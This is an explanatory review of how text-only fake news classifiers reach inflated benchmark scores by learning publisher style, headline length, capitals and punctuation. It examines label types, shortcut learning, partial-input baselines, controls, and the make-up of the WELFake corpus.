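# Detecting fake news from text: how headline length, capitals, punctuation and house style inflate classifier scores

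## How news text is labelled and classified, and what a shortcut is

Fake news detection is a branch of natural language processing, the field of computer science that deals with human language. Researchers train programs to sort news items into false and genuine ones. In *A Survey on Natural Language Processing for Fake News Detection*, Oshikawa, Qian and Wang (2018) define fake news as false stories that appear to be news. Some researchers also require an intention to deceive, and some count satire. The main reason to automate the task is speed, since a professional fact-checker may need several hours or even days for one claim, as Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021) report in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*.

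Their opening example shows why fact-checking takes so long. In a 2020 presidential debate, Donald Trump claimed that he had brought back 700,000 manufacturing jobs and that Obama and Biden had brought back nothing. To check this, a journalist has to find employment figures for both presidencies, judge the sources and choose a fair starting date. PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation, found a gain of about 450,000 under Trump before the pandemic and 916,000 under Obama, counting from the recovery after the Great Recession. It rated the statement false. The sentence would have had the same grammar, length and tone if the numbers had been right. Its veracity (whether its claims are true) depends on employment statistics that it doesn't contain.

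Automated fact-checking systems therefore usually pick out a claim, retrieve evidence about it and compare the two. Many fake news classifiers skip the evidence and use only the article's text. Guo and colleagues object that surface patterns cannot expose well-presented misinformation. Yet researchers report accuracies above 99% for text-only classifiers on ISOT, a public collection of about 45,000 articles. Verma (2026) suggests in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* that either the problem is easier than it looks or the scores measure something other than whether the articles are true.

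### From articles to a score

An experiment usually starts with a collection of articles, each labelled "fake" or "real". The researchers then make a random split, shuffling the articles and dividing them into one part for training the classifier and another for testing it. Verma uses 70% for training, 20% for testing and 10% for validation, which means choosing among candidate models before the test. Because the split is random, every part contains the same publishers, topics and writing habits.

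The text then has to become numbers. The older method, still common, is TF-IDF, which represents a text by its word counts and gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection. In Verma's version, a term that occurs tf times in an article, and that appears in df of the N training articles, gets the weight

(1 + ln tf) × (ln((1 + N) / (1 + df)) + 1).

With a training set of 9,999 articles, a word that occurs once in the article being classified has a weight of 1 if it appears in every training article, and about 5.6 if it appears in only 99 of them. A final rescaling gives all articles vectors of the same length, so that long articles do not dominate. A linear classifier such as logistic regression then learns one number per term, positive if the term points towards "fake" and negative if it points towards "real". It multiplies each term's weight by this number and adds up the results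 to get a score.

How a text is prepared determines which cues the classifier can use. Before counting words, Verma's linear pipeline converts all letters to lower case and deletes digits and nearly all punctuation. This removes capital letters and exclamation marks, which are both surface style cues. Such cues are properties of how a text is written that can be measured without knowing whether its claims are true. The pipeline keeps word choice, which may be just as much a matter of style.

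The main alternative to TF-IDF is a transformer, a neural network that has already learned from a large body of general text and processes words in context. Researchers fine-tune it by continuing its training on the labelled articles. Verma fine-tuned DistilBERT, a fairly small transformer with about 66 million parameters, and left the punctuation in.

Either kind of model gives each test article a score, and a cutoff turns the score into a verdict. Suppose a test set has 1,000 articles, 400 of them labelled fake, and the classifier produces these verdicts:

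| | Verdict "fake" | Verdict "real" |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled fake (400) | 360 | 40 |
| Labelled real (600) | 60 | 540 |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct, here 900 out of 1,000, or 0.90. Precision is the share of "fake" verdicts that are correct, 360 out of 420, or 0.86. Recall is the share of fake articles that the classifier catches, 360 out of 400, or 0.90. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.88. F1 is 0.92 when "real" is the target class instead. Macro F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, just under 0.90.

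The class prior is the share of fake articles in the test set, 0.40 in this case, and F1 depends heavily on it. If the same classifier, with its 90% recall and one false alarm in ten real articles, is tested on 100 fake and 900 real articles, it catches 90 fakes and raises 90 false alarms. Precision drops to 0.50 and F1 to 0.64. Accuracy stays at 0.90, the same as labelling every article "real". Benchmarks tend to contain about as many fake articles as real ones, unlike ordinary news streams, so a classifier with a good benchmark F1 can have low precision in use.

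Two further measures need no cutoff and depend only on how the scores rank the articles. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen fake article gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Random scores give about 0.5, whatever the class prior. Average precision is the mean of the precision values at each fake article, going down the list from the highest score. For example, four articles in the order fake, fake, real, fake give precisions of 1, 1 and 0.75, so the average precision is 0.92. The ROC-AUC is only 0.67, because one of the three fakes ranks below the real article. A random ranking has an average precision close to the class prior. When fakes are rare, average precision is more informative than ROC-AUC, because a few real articles near the top of the list lower it sharply.

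### What a label records

All of these measures compare verdicts with labels, so they are only as meaningful as the labels. *Yesterday's News* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2024) distinguishes labels for publishers, articles and claims.

Publisher-level labels take the least work to produce. Experts rate an outlet on its record of factual reporting, and every article from that outlet inherits the rating. *NELA-GT-2018* (2019) labelled 713,534 articles this way, taking ratings for only 194 sources from eight existing assessments. ISOT also labels by publisher, with genuine articles from a single newswire and fake ones from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Such a label records where an article comes from.

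An article's source can be a decent guide to whether it is true, at least for fake news. *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* (2017) collected 389,569 articles from 120 sites that news organisations and fact-checkers had listed as unreliable. A manual check of a random sample could verify fewer than 15% of the articles. The paper defined misinformation broadly, though, to include satire and any article whose claims could not be confirmed.

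The assumption that reliable outlets print true articles looks weaker in medicine. The *Monant Medical Misinformation Dataset* (2022) pairs health articles with claims that fact-checkers have rated. A pair counts as false if the article agrees with a false claim or contradicts a true one. Among pairs from sources rated reliable, 17% were false and 20% true, with nearly all the rest undetermined. Matching tens of thousands of articles to claims surely introduces errors, and the researchers call for further investigation, so the exact shares deserve some caution. Still, labelling all of these articles "real" would make many of the labels wrong.

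Oshikawa and colleagues (2018) also surveyed a collection of 15,500 Facebook posts from 32 pages, 14 devoted to conspiracy theories and 18 to science. Each post is labelled only by the page it came from, and they warned that a model trained on the collection may learn the characteristics of each publisher instead of those of fake news. Such labels are also easy to mistake for the results of fact-checking. *Fake news detection* (D'Ulizia, Caschera and colleagues, 2021) lists the same Facebook posts as fact-checked by researchers, and does the same for TSHP-17 and QProp, two article collections that Verhoeven and colleagues class as publisher-labelled.

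To give an article-level label, someone reads the article and judges it as a whole. In *A Multi-Label Dataset of French Fake News* (2024), the annotators could not see the web address, so that the source would not sway them. The paper names ISOT as a dataset without this safeguard. Such careful labelling limits the size of a dataset, and the study selected only 100 articles. It counts an article as fake news if it describes at least one false or exaggerated fact, so a long and mostly accurate report with one invented fact gets the same label as a complete fabrication.

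Claim-level labels come from fact-checkers who examine one statement at a time. LIAR, the best known collection of this kind, has 12,836 short statements with PolitiFact's verdicts on a six-step scale. For example, PolitiFact rated as true Rick Perry's remark that a wall on the Mexican border "will take literally years". These labels record whether a statement is true, as far as the fact-checkers could establish, but the statements do not look much like news articles. Information about the source still helps classifiers. In results that Oshikawa and colleagues collected, one neural network's accuracy on LIAR rose from 0.255 with the statements alone to 0.415 when it also had details of the speaker, including the speaker's past record of false statements.

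Many datasets mix article-level and publisher-level labels, and the mixture can differ between the two classes. Verhoeven and colleagues describe a common method in which fact-checkers verify the fake articles one by one, and the dataset's builders then fill the "real" class with whatever a few mainstream publishers have printed. A "real" label in such a dataset shows only where an article was published.

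### Artefacts, confounds and shortcuts

A dataset artefact is a pattern that correlates with the label because of how the data were collected rather than the task itself. Every publisher has a house style, meaning its usual wording, formatting and headline habits. If all the genuine articles in a collection come from one newspaper that spells "per cent" as two words, that spelling predicts "real", although it has no bearing on truth. Artefacts can also arise without a difference in publisher. In some datasets, volunteers made the fake articles by rewriting genuine ones, and Verhoeven and colleagues point out that a classifier can then tell the original journalists' habits from the volunteers'.

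Artefacts in news data usually come from a confound, a third factor that influences both a feature of the text and the label, so that the two are correlated although neither affects the other. The publisher is one such factor because it sets the house style and, under publisher-level labelling, also determines the label. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a close parallel in medical imaging. A classifier detected pneumonia well in X-rays from the hospitals it had trained on, but surprisingly badly in X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had far more cases than others.

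A shortcut is a decision rule, learned by a model, that relies on an artefact in the data. It works on the benchmark and fails where the artefact is absent. A model may well not use every artefact available to it. In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the shapes swapped places it did no better than guessing, because it had learned location instead of shape. A test set drawn in the same way as the training set could not have revealed this, since location and shape both give the right answer on every picture in it. A random split of a news dataset produces the same kind of test set.

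### Why the benchmark score is a biased estimate

Verma states the problem formally. Let d be an article and y its label, with y = 1 for fake. What a user of a classifier f cares about is its error rate in deployment, the probability that f(d) differs from y for articles in the stream where the classifier will work. What an experiment estimates is the same probability for articles drawn from the benchmark. Now write each article as a pair d = (s, c). The provenance signature s covers the regularities of style, formatting and editing that come from the publisher, and c is the veracity-bearing content. The mutual information

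I(s; y) = Σ p(s, y) log₂ [ p(s, y) / (p(s) p(y)) ]

measures in bits how strongly s and y depend on each other, and it is zero if they are independent. Verma's condition for trouble is that I(s; y) is much larger in the benchmark than in deployment.

Suppose s has only two values, "wire style" and "web style", and half of all articles are fake. In the benchmark, every fake article has web style and every real one has wire style, so I(s; y) is 1 bit. In deployment, 60% of fake articles and 40% of real ones have web style, so I(s; y) is about 0.03 bits. The rule "web style means fake" makes no errors on the benchmark but is wrong 40% of the time in deployment. A rule that relied on c and misclassified 10% of articles in both settings would be far more useful, but it would score lower than the style rule on the benchmark.

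Ten times as many articles from the same publishers would make the estimate of the benchmark error more precise, but the estimate would still be zero, not 40%. Training on those articles could not steer a model towards content either. As Verma notes, the benchmark contains no two articles from the same publisher that differ in veracity, so a perfect rule based on s and a perfect rule based on c would have the same error rate, and the model will learn whichever is easier.

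Geirhos and colleagues observe that opportunities for shortcuts rarely disappear as datasets grow, but more diverse data may help. Verhoeven and colleagues, who studied many publishers over several years, found some initial evidence that scale and diversity together improve performance on unfamiliar material.

The argument also rests on two disputable assumptions. The first is that s and c are separable, but they overlap. Never naming sources, for example, is a habit of style, and it also bears on whether an outlet's stories are true. The second is that provenance predicts the label less well in deployment. For a moderator who handled only the publishers in the training set, the benchmark score might be a fair guide. Experiments are needed to measure how large the bias is in practice.

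### The precedent: models that ignore half the question

Researchers had met the same difficulty in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or leaves it open. For SNLI, a large dataset for this task, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each type. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The correct label depends on the premise, yet the classifier was right 67.0% of the time without it, against 34.3% for always guessing the most common label.

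The clues came from the workers' habits. To write a contradiction, they often added a word such as "nobody" or "never". To write a sentence that might or might not be true, they often made it longer by adding details. Half of all hypotheses with at least 12 tokens (words or punctuation marks) belonged to this undecided class. Full-scale models apparently used the same clues. The best of the three that Gururangan and colleagues retested scored 93.4% on the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had got right and 72.7% on the others. Deleting the easy examples may not solve the problem, because if every contradiction containing "no" is removed, "no" becomes a sign that a sentence is not a contradiction.

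In the same year, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the test on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. On six of them, their hypothesis-only model clearly beat always guessing the most common label, and on one of those six it also beat the best published result from models that used both sentences. On the other four it did no better than guessing the most common label, so the weakness depends on the dataset rather than the task itself. They recommended that anyone reporting results on such data include this check. It is an example of what researchers now call a partial-input baseline, a model given only a part of the input that should not be enough to determine the label. Geirhos and colleagues later grouped similar cases from language, vision and other fields under the name "shortcut learning".

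The same problem appears when language models write the hypotheses instead of crowd workers. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers without the premise again scored well. Those trained on one language model's sentences worked better on other language models' sentences than on human ones, which might mean that the models share something like a house style. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) proposes giving less weight in training to examples that a hypothesis-only model can already classify easily. This raised accuracy on SNLI by just 0.20 points, but SNLI's own test set has the same artefacts, so it is poorly suited to showing the benefit.

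A text-only fake news classifier is much like a hypothesis-only model. The article corresponds to the hypothesis, and the evidence that a fact-checker would consult corresponds to the missing premise. Poliak and colleagues allow for one legitimate way to score well without the premise, which is to use background knowledge about the world. A transformer trained on a great deal of text may well have learned facts that contradict a false article. That explanation works less well for a linear classifier that is trained from scratch and adds up weighted word counts. Verma argues that when such a classifier and a transformer score about equally high on the same dataset, the information that separates the classes is probably shallow.

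## Headline length, capital letters and punctuation as cues

Public advice on spotting fake news often starts with how a headline looks. FactCheck.org and the BBC, among others, warn readers about words in capital letters and excessive punctuation. *Detection of fake news on CoViD-19 on Web Search Engines* (2021) turned this advice into features that a program can count, and in its data the headlines labelled fake had more punctuation and more upper-case words than the real ones. Headline length is another surface style cue.

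### The original study

Horne and Adalı (2017), in *This Just In*, reported that fake articles differ from real ones even more in their headlines than in their bodies, and later work on headlines often starts from this finding. They had very little data. The US news site BuzzFeed had listed 60 fake and 60 real election stories that drew exceptional engagement on Facebook in the nine months before the 2016 presidential vote. Horne and Adalı dropped the opinion pieces and satire, which left 35 fake stories and 36 real ones. They then built their own political collection of 75 fake, 75 real and 75 satirical stories, picked at random from 24 outlets. They also used 4,233 articles from an earlier study, but these were all real news or satire.

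The labels in the political collection are close to publisher-level. The ten real outlets, including the BBC and the Wall Street Journal, came from a published list of the most trusted news sources. The eight fake ones, including Infowars, came from a list of misleading websites, and each had published at least one story that fact-checkers had rated false.

Horne and Adalı computed several dozen features for every headline and every article body, in three groups. Stylistic features include counts of nouns, punctuation marks, words in all capitals and stop words (very common words such as "the" and "on"). Complexity features include words per sentence, average word length and readability formulas. Psychological features count words from dictionaries of emotion, certainty, risk and similar themes. They then tested whether each feature differed significantly between the classes, using analysis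 of variance, which compares averages, for roughly normally distributed features and the Wilcoxon rank sum test, which compares rankings, for the rest.

In both the BuzzFeed stories and the political collection, fake headlines were longer and had more all-capital words and proper nouns, but fewer nouns overall and a smaller share of stop words. Exclamation marks were more common in fake headlines only in the political collection. One example of a fake headline begins "BREAKING BOMBSHELL: NYPD Blows Whistle on New Hillary Emails" and continues with a list of alleged crimes. It has 21 words, including three stop words and three words in capitals. The capitals count includes ordinary abbreviations such as NYPD. The example of a real headline, "Preexisting Conditions and Republican Plans to Replace Obamacare", has eight words, two of them stop words and none in capitals.

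Horne and Adalı concluded that fake news writers pack their claims into the headline for people who will not read further. They distinguished this from clickbait, which tends to use more stop words and slang. Their explanation may well be right, but eight websites that merely had similar headline habits would produce the same numbers.

A linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin, was trained to predict the label from only four features. For headlines, these were the share of stop words, the number of nouns, average word length and the Flesch-Kincaid grade, a readability score. The test was five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of the data, tests on the rest and repeats this until every article has been tested once. In the political collection, the classifier was right for 78% of headlines and 71% of bodies, where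 guessing would give 50%.

Capitals were not among the four features, and length entered only through the readability grade, which is

0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59.

Adding four words to a one-sentence headline raises its reading grade by about 1.6, but using words that average 0.2 fewer syllables lowers it by about 2.4. Fake headlines could therefore be longer and still get lower grades, as they did in both collections.

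The evidence that headlines are more revealing than bodies is weaker than it looks from the 78% accuracy. On the BuzzFeed stories, bodies did better than headlines (77% against 71%). In the political collection of 150 articles, the seven-point gap is only about 1.4 standard errors if the two results are treated as independent. Horne and Adalı also seem to have chosen the four features by running significance tests on the same articles they used for cross-validation, which tends to inflate accuracy. The headline classifier could hardly separate fake from satirical headlines (55%). Satire sites announce that they are satirical, so the four features aren't specific to deception.

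### What held on larger collections

Shrestha and Spezzano (2021), in *Textual Characteristics of News Title and Body to Detect Fake News*, repeated the analysis on three larger collections because they thought the original data was too small and objected to labels that depended on the source. PolitiFact's fact-checks supplied 378 fake and 460 real political articles. BuzzFeedNews contains 1,561 articles about the 2016 election that nine news agencies had posted on Facebook and that journalists had checked. Shrestha and Spezzano counted the 299 false or partly false ones as fake. GossipCop contains 4,734 fake and 15,025 real celebrity stories. Its fake stories came from a fact-checking site, but all the real ones came from E! Online, an entertainment site, so house style can coincide with the label there too.

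The table compares fake headlines with real ones in the two studies.

| Headline feature | Horne and Adalı | Shrestha and Spezzano |
|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | more in both collections | more in both political collections, fewer in gossip |
| All-capital words | more in both | more in both political collections, no significant difference in gossip |
| Proper nouns | more in both | more in all three |
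| Nouns | fewer in both | fewer in BuzzFeedNews and GossipCop |
| Share of stop words | lower in both | higher in two of three |
| Exclamation marks | more in one of two | more in all three |
| Average word length | shorter in one of two | shorter in both political collections, longer in gossip |

Proper nouns and exclamation marks held up best, while length and capitals held up only for political news. The stop-word result reversed, although the share of stop words was one of the four features behind the 78%. Fake news headlines had more total punctuation than real ones in one collection and less in another. Shrestha and Spezzano attribute the discrepancies to continuing changes in news writing. A change of publishers seems at least as plausible to me, since the share of stop words depends heavily on whether an outlet writes its headlines as full sentences or drops the small words.

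These results also show only the direction of each difference. With nearly 20,000 articles, a tiny difference passes a significance test, so agreement on direction does not show that a cue is useful. Classification results are more informative. Using the same four headline features and the same kind of classifier as the original study, Shrestha and Spezzano got a ROC-AUC of 0.65 on PolitiFact, 0.71 on BuzzFeedNews and 0.53 on GossipCop, where 0.5 is chance.

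They also tried larger sets of features and other classifiers. A linear support vector machine still did better with headlines than with bodies on the two political collections (0.83 against 0.58 on PolitiFact, 0.67 against 0.61 on BuzzFeedNews), but not on GossipCop (0.59 against 0.62). A random forest, which averages many decision trees and can use combinations of features, was the best classifier throughout. With it, bodies beat headlines on PolitiFact (0.91 against 0.87) and GossipCop (0.78 against 0.72), while headlines stayed ahead on BuzzFeedNews (0.81 against 0.79). So the original ranking of headlines above bodies depends on the classifier and the collection. Headline style still predicted the label in all three collections, though only modestly for gossip.

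Later counts mostly agree about punctuation. *Fake News Theories* (2026) reports that fake headlines contain more question marks, ellipses, exclamation marks and surprising topics, and interprets these as ways to arouse curiosity. *Dac-Fake* (2025) gives averages for whole articles instead of headlines, in a collection of 6,755 political articles from 2015 and 2016. Fake articles averaged 154 capital letters and real ones 140. The fake articles were also shorter (730 tokens against 958), so the difference in rates is larger, at about 21 capitals per 100 tokens against 15. Fake articles averaged 0.68 exclamation marks and real ones 0.24, but many fake articles must have had none, which limits how useful this cue is by itself.

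### How weak cues add up

An invented example shows how accurate a classifier can be using headline length alone. Suppose that fake headlines average 14 words and real ones 10, that both lengths are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4, and that half of all headlines are fake. The best single-threshold rule labels every headline longer than 12 words fake. Its accuracy is Φ(d/2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and d is the standardised difference, the gap between the averages divided by the standard deviation. Here d = (14 − 10) / 4 = 1, so the rule classifies Φ(0.5) ≈ 69% of headlines correctly.

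Two more cues are the number of words in capitals, with d = 0.8, and the number of punctuation marks, with d = 0.6. If they too are normally distributed and the three cues are independent within each class, the best way to combine them is to divide each by its standard deviation, multiply it by its own d and add up the results. The average scores of the two classes then differ by 1² + 0.8² + 0.6² = 2, and the standard deviation of the score within each class is √2. The combined d is 2/√2 = 1.41, which is the square root of the sum of the squares. Accuracy rises to Φ(0.71) = 0.76 without any fact-checking.

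A classifier can be accurate without any single strong cue. An accuracy of 78%, like Horne and Adalı's, corresponds to a combined d of about 1.54, which four independent cues with d = 0.77 each would produce. Real cues overlap, though, which makes them less useful together. For example, long headlines have more room for capitals. If length and capitals had a correlation of 0.5 within each class, the two together would give an accuracy of 70%, instead of the 74% they would give if uncorrelated.

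Suppose next that the classifier is applied to a publisher with the opposite length habit, whose fake headlines average 10 words and whose real ones average 14. The length rule is now right only when a headline is unusual for its class, so its accuracy is Φ(−0.5) = 0.31, worse than guessing. The combined rule's accuracy is exactly 0.50, because length now contributes −1 to the difference between the average scores, cancelling the 0.64 + 0.36 = 1 from the other two cues. A classifier that used only capitals and punctuation would have scored 0.69 on both publishers. On a random split of the original data, it would have scored lower than the combined rule, so a researcher choosing by benchmark score would have rejected it.

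### Which cues survive preprocessing

A classifier can use these cues only if preprocessing leaves them in the text. The example below shows an invented headline after each of three common preprocessing steps.

| Step | Headline |
|---|---|
| Original | SHOCKING: Mayor Hid Report on Poisoned Water!!! |
| Lower case | shocking: mayor hid report on poisoned water!!! |
| Letters only | shocking mayor hid report on poisoned water |
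| Stop words removed | shocking mayor hid report poisoned water |

The first step, lowercasing, removes the capitals, and "uncased" transformers such as uncased BERT do this automatically. The second step removes the punctuation. The word "shocking" remains after every step, and so do the names of people and places, which matters because proper nouns were one of the most consistent differences in the headline studies. Lowercase "hillary" is no longer marked as a name, but a classifier that counts words can still learn a coefficient for it.

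Length is harder to remove. TF-IDF pipelines usually rescale each text's vector to length 1, as Verma's does, but this only weakens the cue. If a headline has n different words with equal weights, each word has a weight of 1/√n after rescaling, so the weights add up to √n. That total is 3.16 for a 10-word headline and 3.74 for a 14-word one, a difference of 18%, compared with 40% before rescaling. A linear classifier could still recover length, but only by giving nearly every word in its vocabulary a small extra weight towards "fake", and the differences between individual words easily outweigh this. Transformers process tokens with numbered positions, so they can pick up length directly unless every input has been cut to the same size.

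Punctuation cues can also result from how a dataset was prepared. *Detecting Fake News Using Machine Learning* (Norman, 2023), a high-school student's paper, found that quotation marks, apostrophes and dashes were the tokens in ISOT's article bodies that pointed most strongly to "real". Every real article contained these characters and no fake article did, apparently because someone had stripped them from the fake ones when preparing the data. Deleting them from all the articles lowered a linear classifier's accuracy from 99.97% to 97.89%, which is still very high. The check is simple but useful, since the cue it exposed did not even reflect the publishers' style.

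Word choice alone seems to be enough for fairly high scores on headlines. Cao, Nguyen and Zafarani (2025), in *Is Less Really More?*, lowercased all text and fine-tuned XLNet, a transformer, on headlines only. Accuracy was 82.25% on ReCOVery, a collection of COVID-19 news, and 85.21% on Fake_And_Real_News, compared with 95.55% and 97.60% for full articles. Always guessing the more common label would give about 65% and 52%. Headlines in ReCOVery averaged 16 tokens, about 1.5% of the length of the full text.

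Cao and colleagues wanted to make detection more efficient, and they concluded that headlines cannot replace the article. Their results also serve as a partial-input baseline. Given only the author's name, their model reached 77% on ReCOVery, which is hard to explain by anything in the news itself. Names may carry some information about reliability, but they also identify publishers. On ISOT, Verma's linear pipeline reached an F1 of 0.93 from headlines alone.

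For *Headline-Based Indonesian Political Misinformation Classification*, Yudanto, Qonita and colleagues (2026) collected 5,132 political headlines. The 2,592 valid ones came from the politics section of DetikNews, a news site, and the 2,540 false ones from TurnBackHoax, an archive run by fact-checkers. The researchers lowercased everything, deleted punctuation, numbers and stop words, and removed terms that might reveal the source, such as the archive's name and the words for "viral", "account" and "video".

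A naive Bayes classifier, which combines word frequencies as if words occurred independently, reached 87.5% accuracy. A linear support vector machine reached 87.1%, a small neural network 87.3%, and IndoBERT, a transformer trained on Indonesian text, 90.3%. The test set had only 513 headlines, and none of the differences between models was statistically significant.

One entry in the archive consists of a tag meaning "false", the word "Video" and, in quotation marks, the claim that Lebanese fighters attacked an Israeli tank. This is a fact-checker's heading for a false claim, and its wording may differ from the headline or post that people shared. The cleaning rules remove the tag and the word "video", the most obvious traces of the archive, but the remaining text still isn't worded like a news desk's headline. The classifiers may therefore partly be separating fact-checkers' summaries from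 journalists' headlines.

Yudanto and colleagues suspect a shortcut because simple classifiers did nearly as well as the transformer and different models made similar errors. Full articles had also given much higher scores in preliminary tests, which is why they kept only the headlines. They did not test on other sources, so they call the shortcut plausible but unproven. IndoBERT's mistakes are consistent with a shortcut. It labeled as real a false, neutrally worded headline about the success of a government farming project, and it labeled as fake a genuine headline about an uproar over Chinese gifts that Trump's entourage had thrown away.

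### Controls for headline cues

The simplest control is a classifier that receives only three numbers per headline: the count of words, of all-capital words and of punctuation marks. It should use the same split as the full model. In the invented example it would score 0.76, so a full model scoring 0.80 on the same data would gain only four points from everything else in the headline. The closest published figures come from Shrestha and Spezzano, who ran their random forest on stylistic headline features alone. On BuzzFeedNews this gave a ROC-AUC of 0.81, the same to two decimals as all their headline features together. Their stylistic features are much broader than the three counts, though, and include parts of speech and pronouns. Even if the counts score low, a dataset may still contain a shortcut in word choice, as the Indonesian data probably does.

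Matching removes a cue from the data. To remove length, for example, the researcher pairs each fake headline with a real one of the same length and discards the headlines that have no partner. In the invented example, 62% of each class would remain after matching on length, and 48% after matching on all three cues. The three counts can't separate fake from real headlines in that last set, so whatever accuracy a retrained model reaches there must come from something else.

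Besides discarding data, matching on length keeps mostly the shorter fake headlines and the longer real ones, which are unusual for their class and may come from particular publishers. Gururangan and colleagues warned of a similar side effect in natural language inference data, where deleting the easy examples can create new artefacts.

Stratifying by length keeps every headline and gives separate results for each length. Accuracy can mislead here because the proportion of fake headlines changes with length. Among the invented headlines with exactly 16 words, 73% are fake, so calling all of them fake gives an accuracy of 0.73 without any skill. ROC-AUC within each length group avoids this problem. A classifier that uses only length gives all 16-word headlines the same score, so its ROC-AUC in that group is 0.5.

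A third option is to rewrite all headlines in one format before training and testing. The simplest version converts them to lower case, removes symbols and limits the number of words. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) similarly capped article length. A more ambitious version has a language model rephrase every headline in the same neutral style. Real and fake headlines have to go through the same process, or the rewriting becomes a cue the classifier can use.

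Kelk, Basseri and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Fake News Detection*, tried something similar on fact-checking data. Their classifier received a claim and ten search results as evidence, and labelled the claim true, false or mixed. Earlier work had found that such models did as well or better without the claim, which suggests that they relied on the tone of the evidence. The researchers therefore reduced the stylistic cues in claims and evidence, for instance by keeping only nouns, verbs and adjectives, or by using a neural model to make formal text informal. They then measured how much adding the claim to the evidence raised macro F1.

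On claims from the fact-checking site Snopes, including the claim barely changed macro F1 (−0.003) when the text was not rewritten. It raised macro F1 by 0.046 after the filter for nouns, verbs and adjectives, and by 0.028 after the change to informal style. On PolitiFact's claims, including the claim did not help with any form of preprocessing. The style rewriting was run only on Snopes because it required so much computing. All of these macro F1 scores were between about 0.28 and 0.34, roughly what random guessing gives on three equally common classes, so the gains are weak evidence that the models had begun to reason about the claims.

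Rewriting can also change the facts. One of their examples is a claim that Melania Trump had said Native Americans protesting against a pipeline should "go back to India". The rewritten version had her telling them to "travel to India", which is not quite the same allegation, but the label stayed the same. Anyone who uses this control on headlines would have to check a sample of the rewritten ones against the originals to make sure the people, numbers and accusations haven't changed.

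## WELFake: what the merged corpus contains and what headline-only models score

WELFake, a popular benchmark for fake news detection in English, has 72,134 stories, of which 35,028 are labelled real and 37,106 fake. The largest collection in Shrestha and Spezzano's headline study had just under 20,000. Verma, Agrawal and colleagues presented the corpus in *WELFake* (2021), along with a classifier of the same name. They built it by merging four existing datasets: Kaggle, McIntire, Reuters and BuzzFeed Political. According to the corpus's entry in the research archive Zenodo, *WELFake dataset for fake news detection in text data*, they did this to provide more training text and to prevent overfitting, in which a classifier learns peculiarities of its training data that do not hold elsewhere. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim of "unbiased" output.

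### The original classifier

The WELFake classifier first cleans the text and computes linguistic features, which measure writing patterns. The abstract describes this phase as validating the veracity of the news, but writing patterns alone cannot do that. In the second phase, the classifier combines the features with word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, and decides the label by vote. Verma and colleagues based the embeddings on word frequencies. They report an improvement of up to 1.73% over earlier work based on Word2vec, which learns a word's numbers by predicting its neighbours in a text.

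The reported accuracy is 96.73%, an improvement of 1.31% on the transformer BERT and of 4.25% on a convolutional neural network, which looks for short patterns in the text. *A novel approach to fake news classification using LSTM-based deep learning models* (Padalko, Chomko and Chumachenko, 2024) lists the 96.73% as the result of a support vector machine. The paper's own best model, a neural network that processes the text in both directions and weights important words more heavily, reached 97.66%. The paper also lists another team's support vector machine, which reached only 90.05% on WELFake. The two support vector machines differ by almost seven points, presumably because of their features and preprocessing, while the neural network leads the better one by less than a point.

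A method based on word frequencies and writing patterns therefore did about as well as neural networks. Verma (2026) treats such ties as a sign of shallow cues.

### Where the articles came from

The names of the four components are ambiguous. Kaggle is a dataset-sharing website that hosts several fake news collections. *RELIANCE* (2024) uses one with 20,800 articles labelled reliable or unreliable. The "Kaggle dataset" in *FNDEX* (2024) has 21,417 real and 23,481 fake articles, for a total of 44,898, the same as ISOT. *Combating Fake News* (Sharma et al., 2019) lists a third, with about 13,000 articles from October and November 2016, all fake according to BS Detector, a tool that flags unreliable websites.

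The "Reuters" component is the most important to identify because all of ISOT's real articles come from Reuters. The references in the Zenodo record include seven other datasets but not ISOT, and Padalko and colleagues cite a different group of researchers, Shu and colleagues, for the Reuters part. Judging by the numbers, though, the component appears to be ISOT. The table adds up the known sizes and assigns the remainder to BuzzFeed.

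| Component | Articles | What the labels are based on |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters, if it is ISOT | 44,898 | Reuters against websites flagged by PolitiFact and Wikipedia |
| Kaggle | 20,800 | "reliable" against "unreliable" |
| McIntire | 6,335 | "real" against "fake", apparently by outlet |
| BuzzFeed Political | 101 (remainder) | a verified list of individual stories |
| WELFake | 72,134 | |

A remainder of 101 is plausible, because BuzzFeed's original list had 120 stories and Horne and Adalı kept 71 of them. The class totals also fit: without ISOT's articles, WELFake has 13,611 real and 13,625 fake articles, the almost even split that two balanced collections would produce. *RELIANCE* puts the Kaggle set at roughly 51% reliable and 49% unreliable.

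*When Benchmarks Mislead*, however, reports that an exact string comparison found no overlap between WELFake and ISOT. Exact matching misses copies of an article that differ by a single space or in how the headline and body were joined. A comparison that ignored spacing and punctuation would be more convincing. Until someone publishes one, the totals make it likely that WELFake contains all of ISOT, which would then supply 62% of WELFake's articles. If so, training on either collection and testing on the other would not be a true cross-corpus test, which requires collections gathered separately.

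The Kaggle labels are harder to trace. *RELIANCE* says the real articles were scraped from Reuters and the fake ones came from sites that PolitiFact and Wikipedia had identified as unreliable. The ISOT team collected its articles this way, and its collection is also on Kaggle, so the description may mix up the two. If it is correct, Reuters supplies even more of WELFake's real class. The labels "reliable" and "unreliable" also suit an outlet better than a claim.

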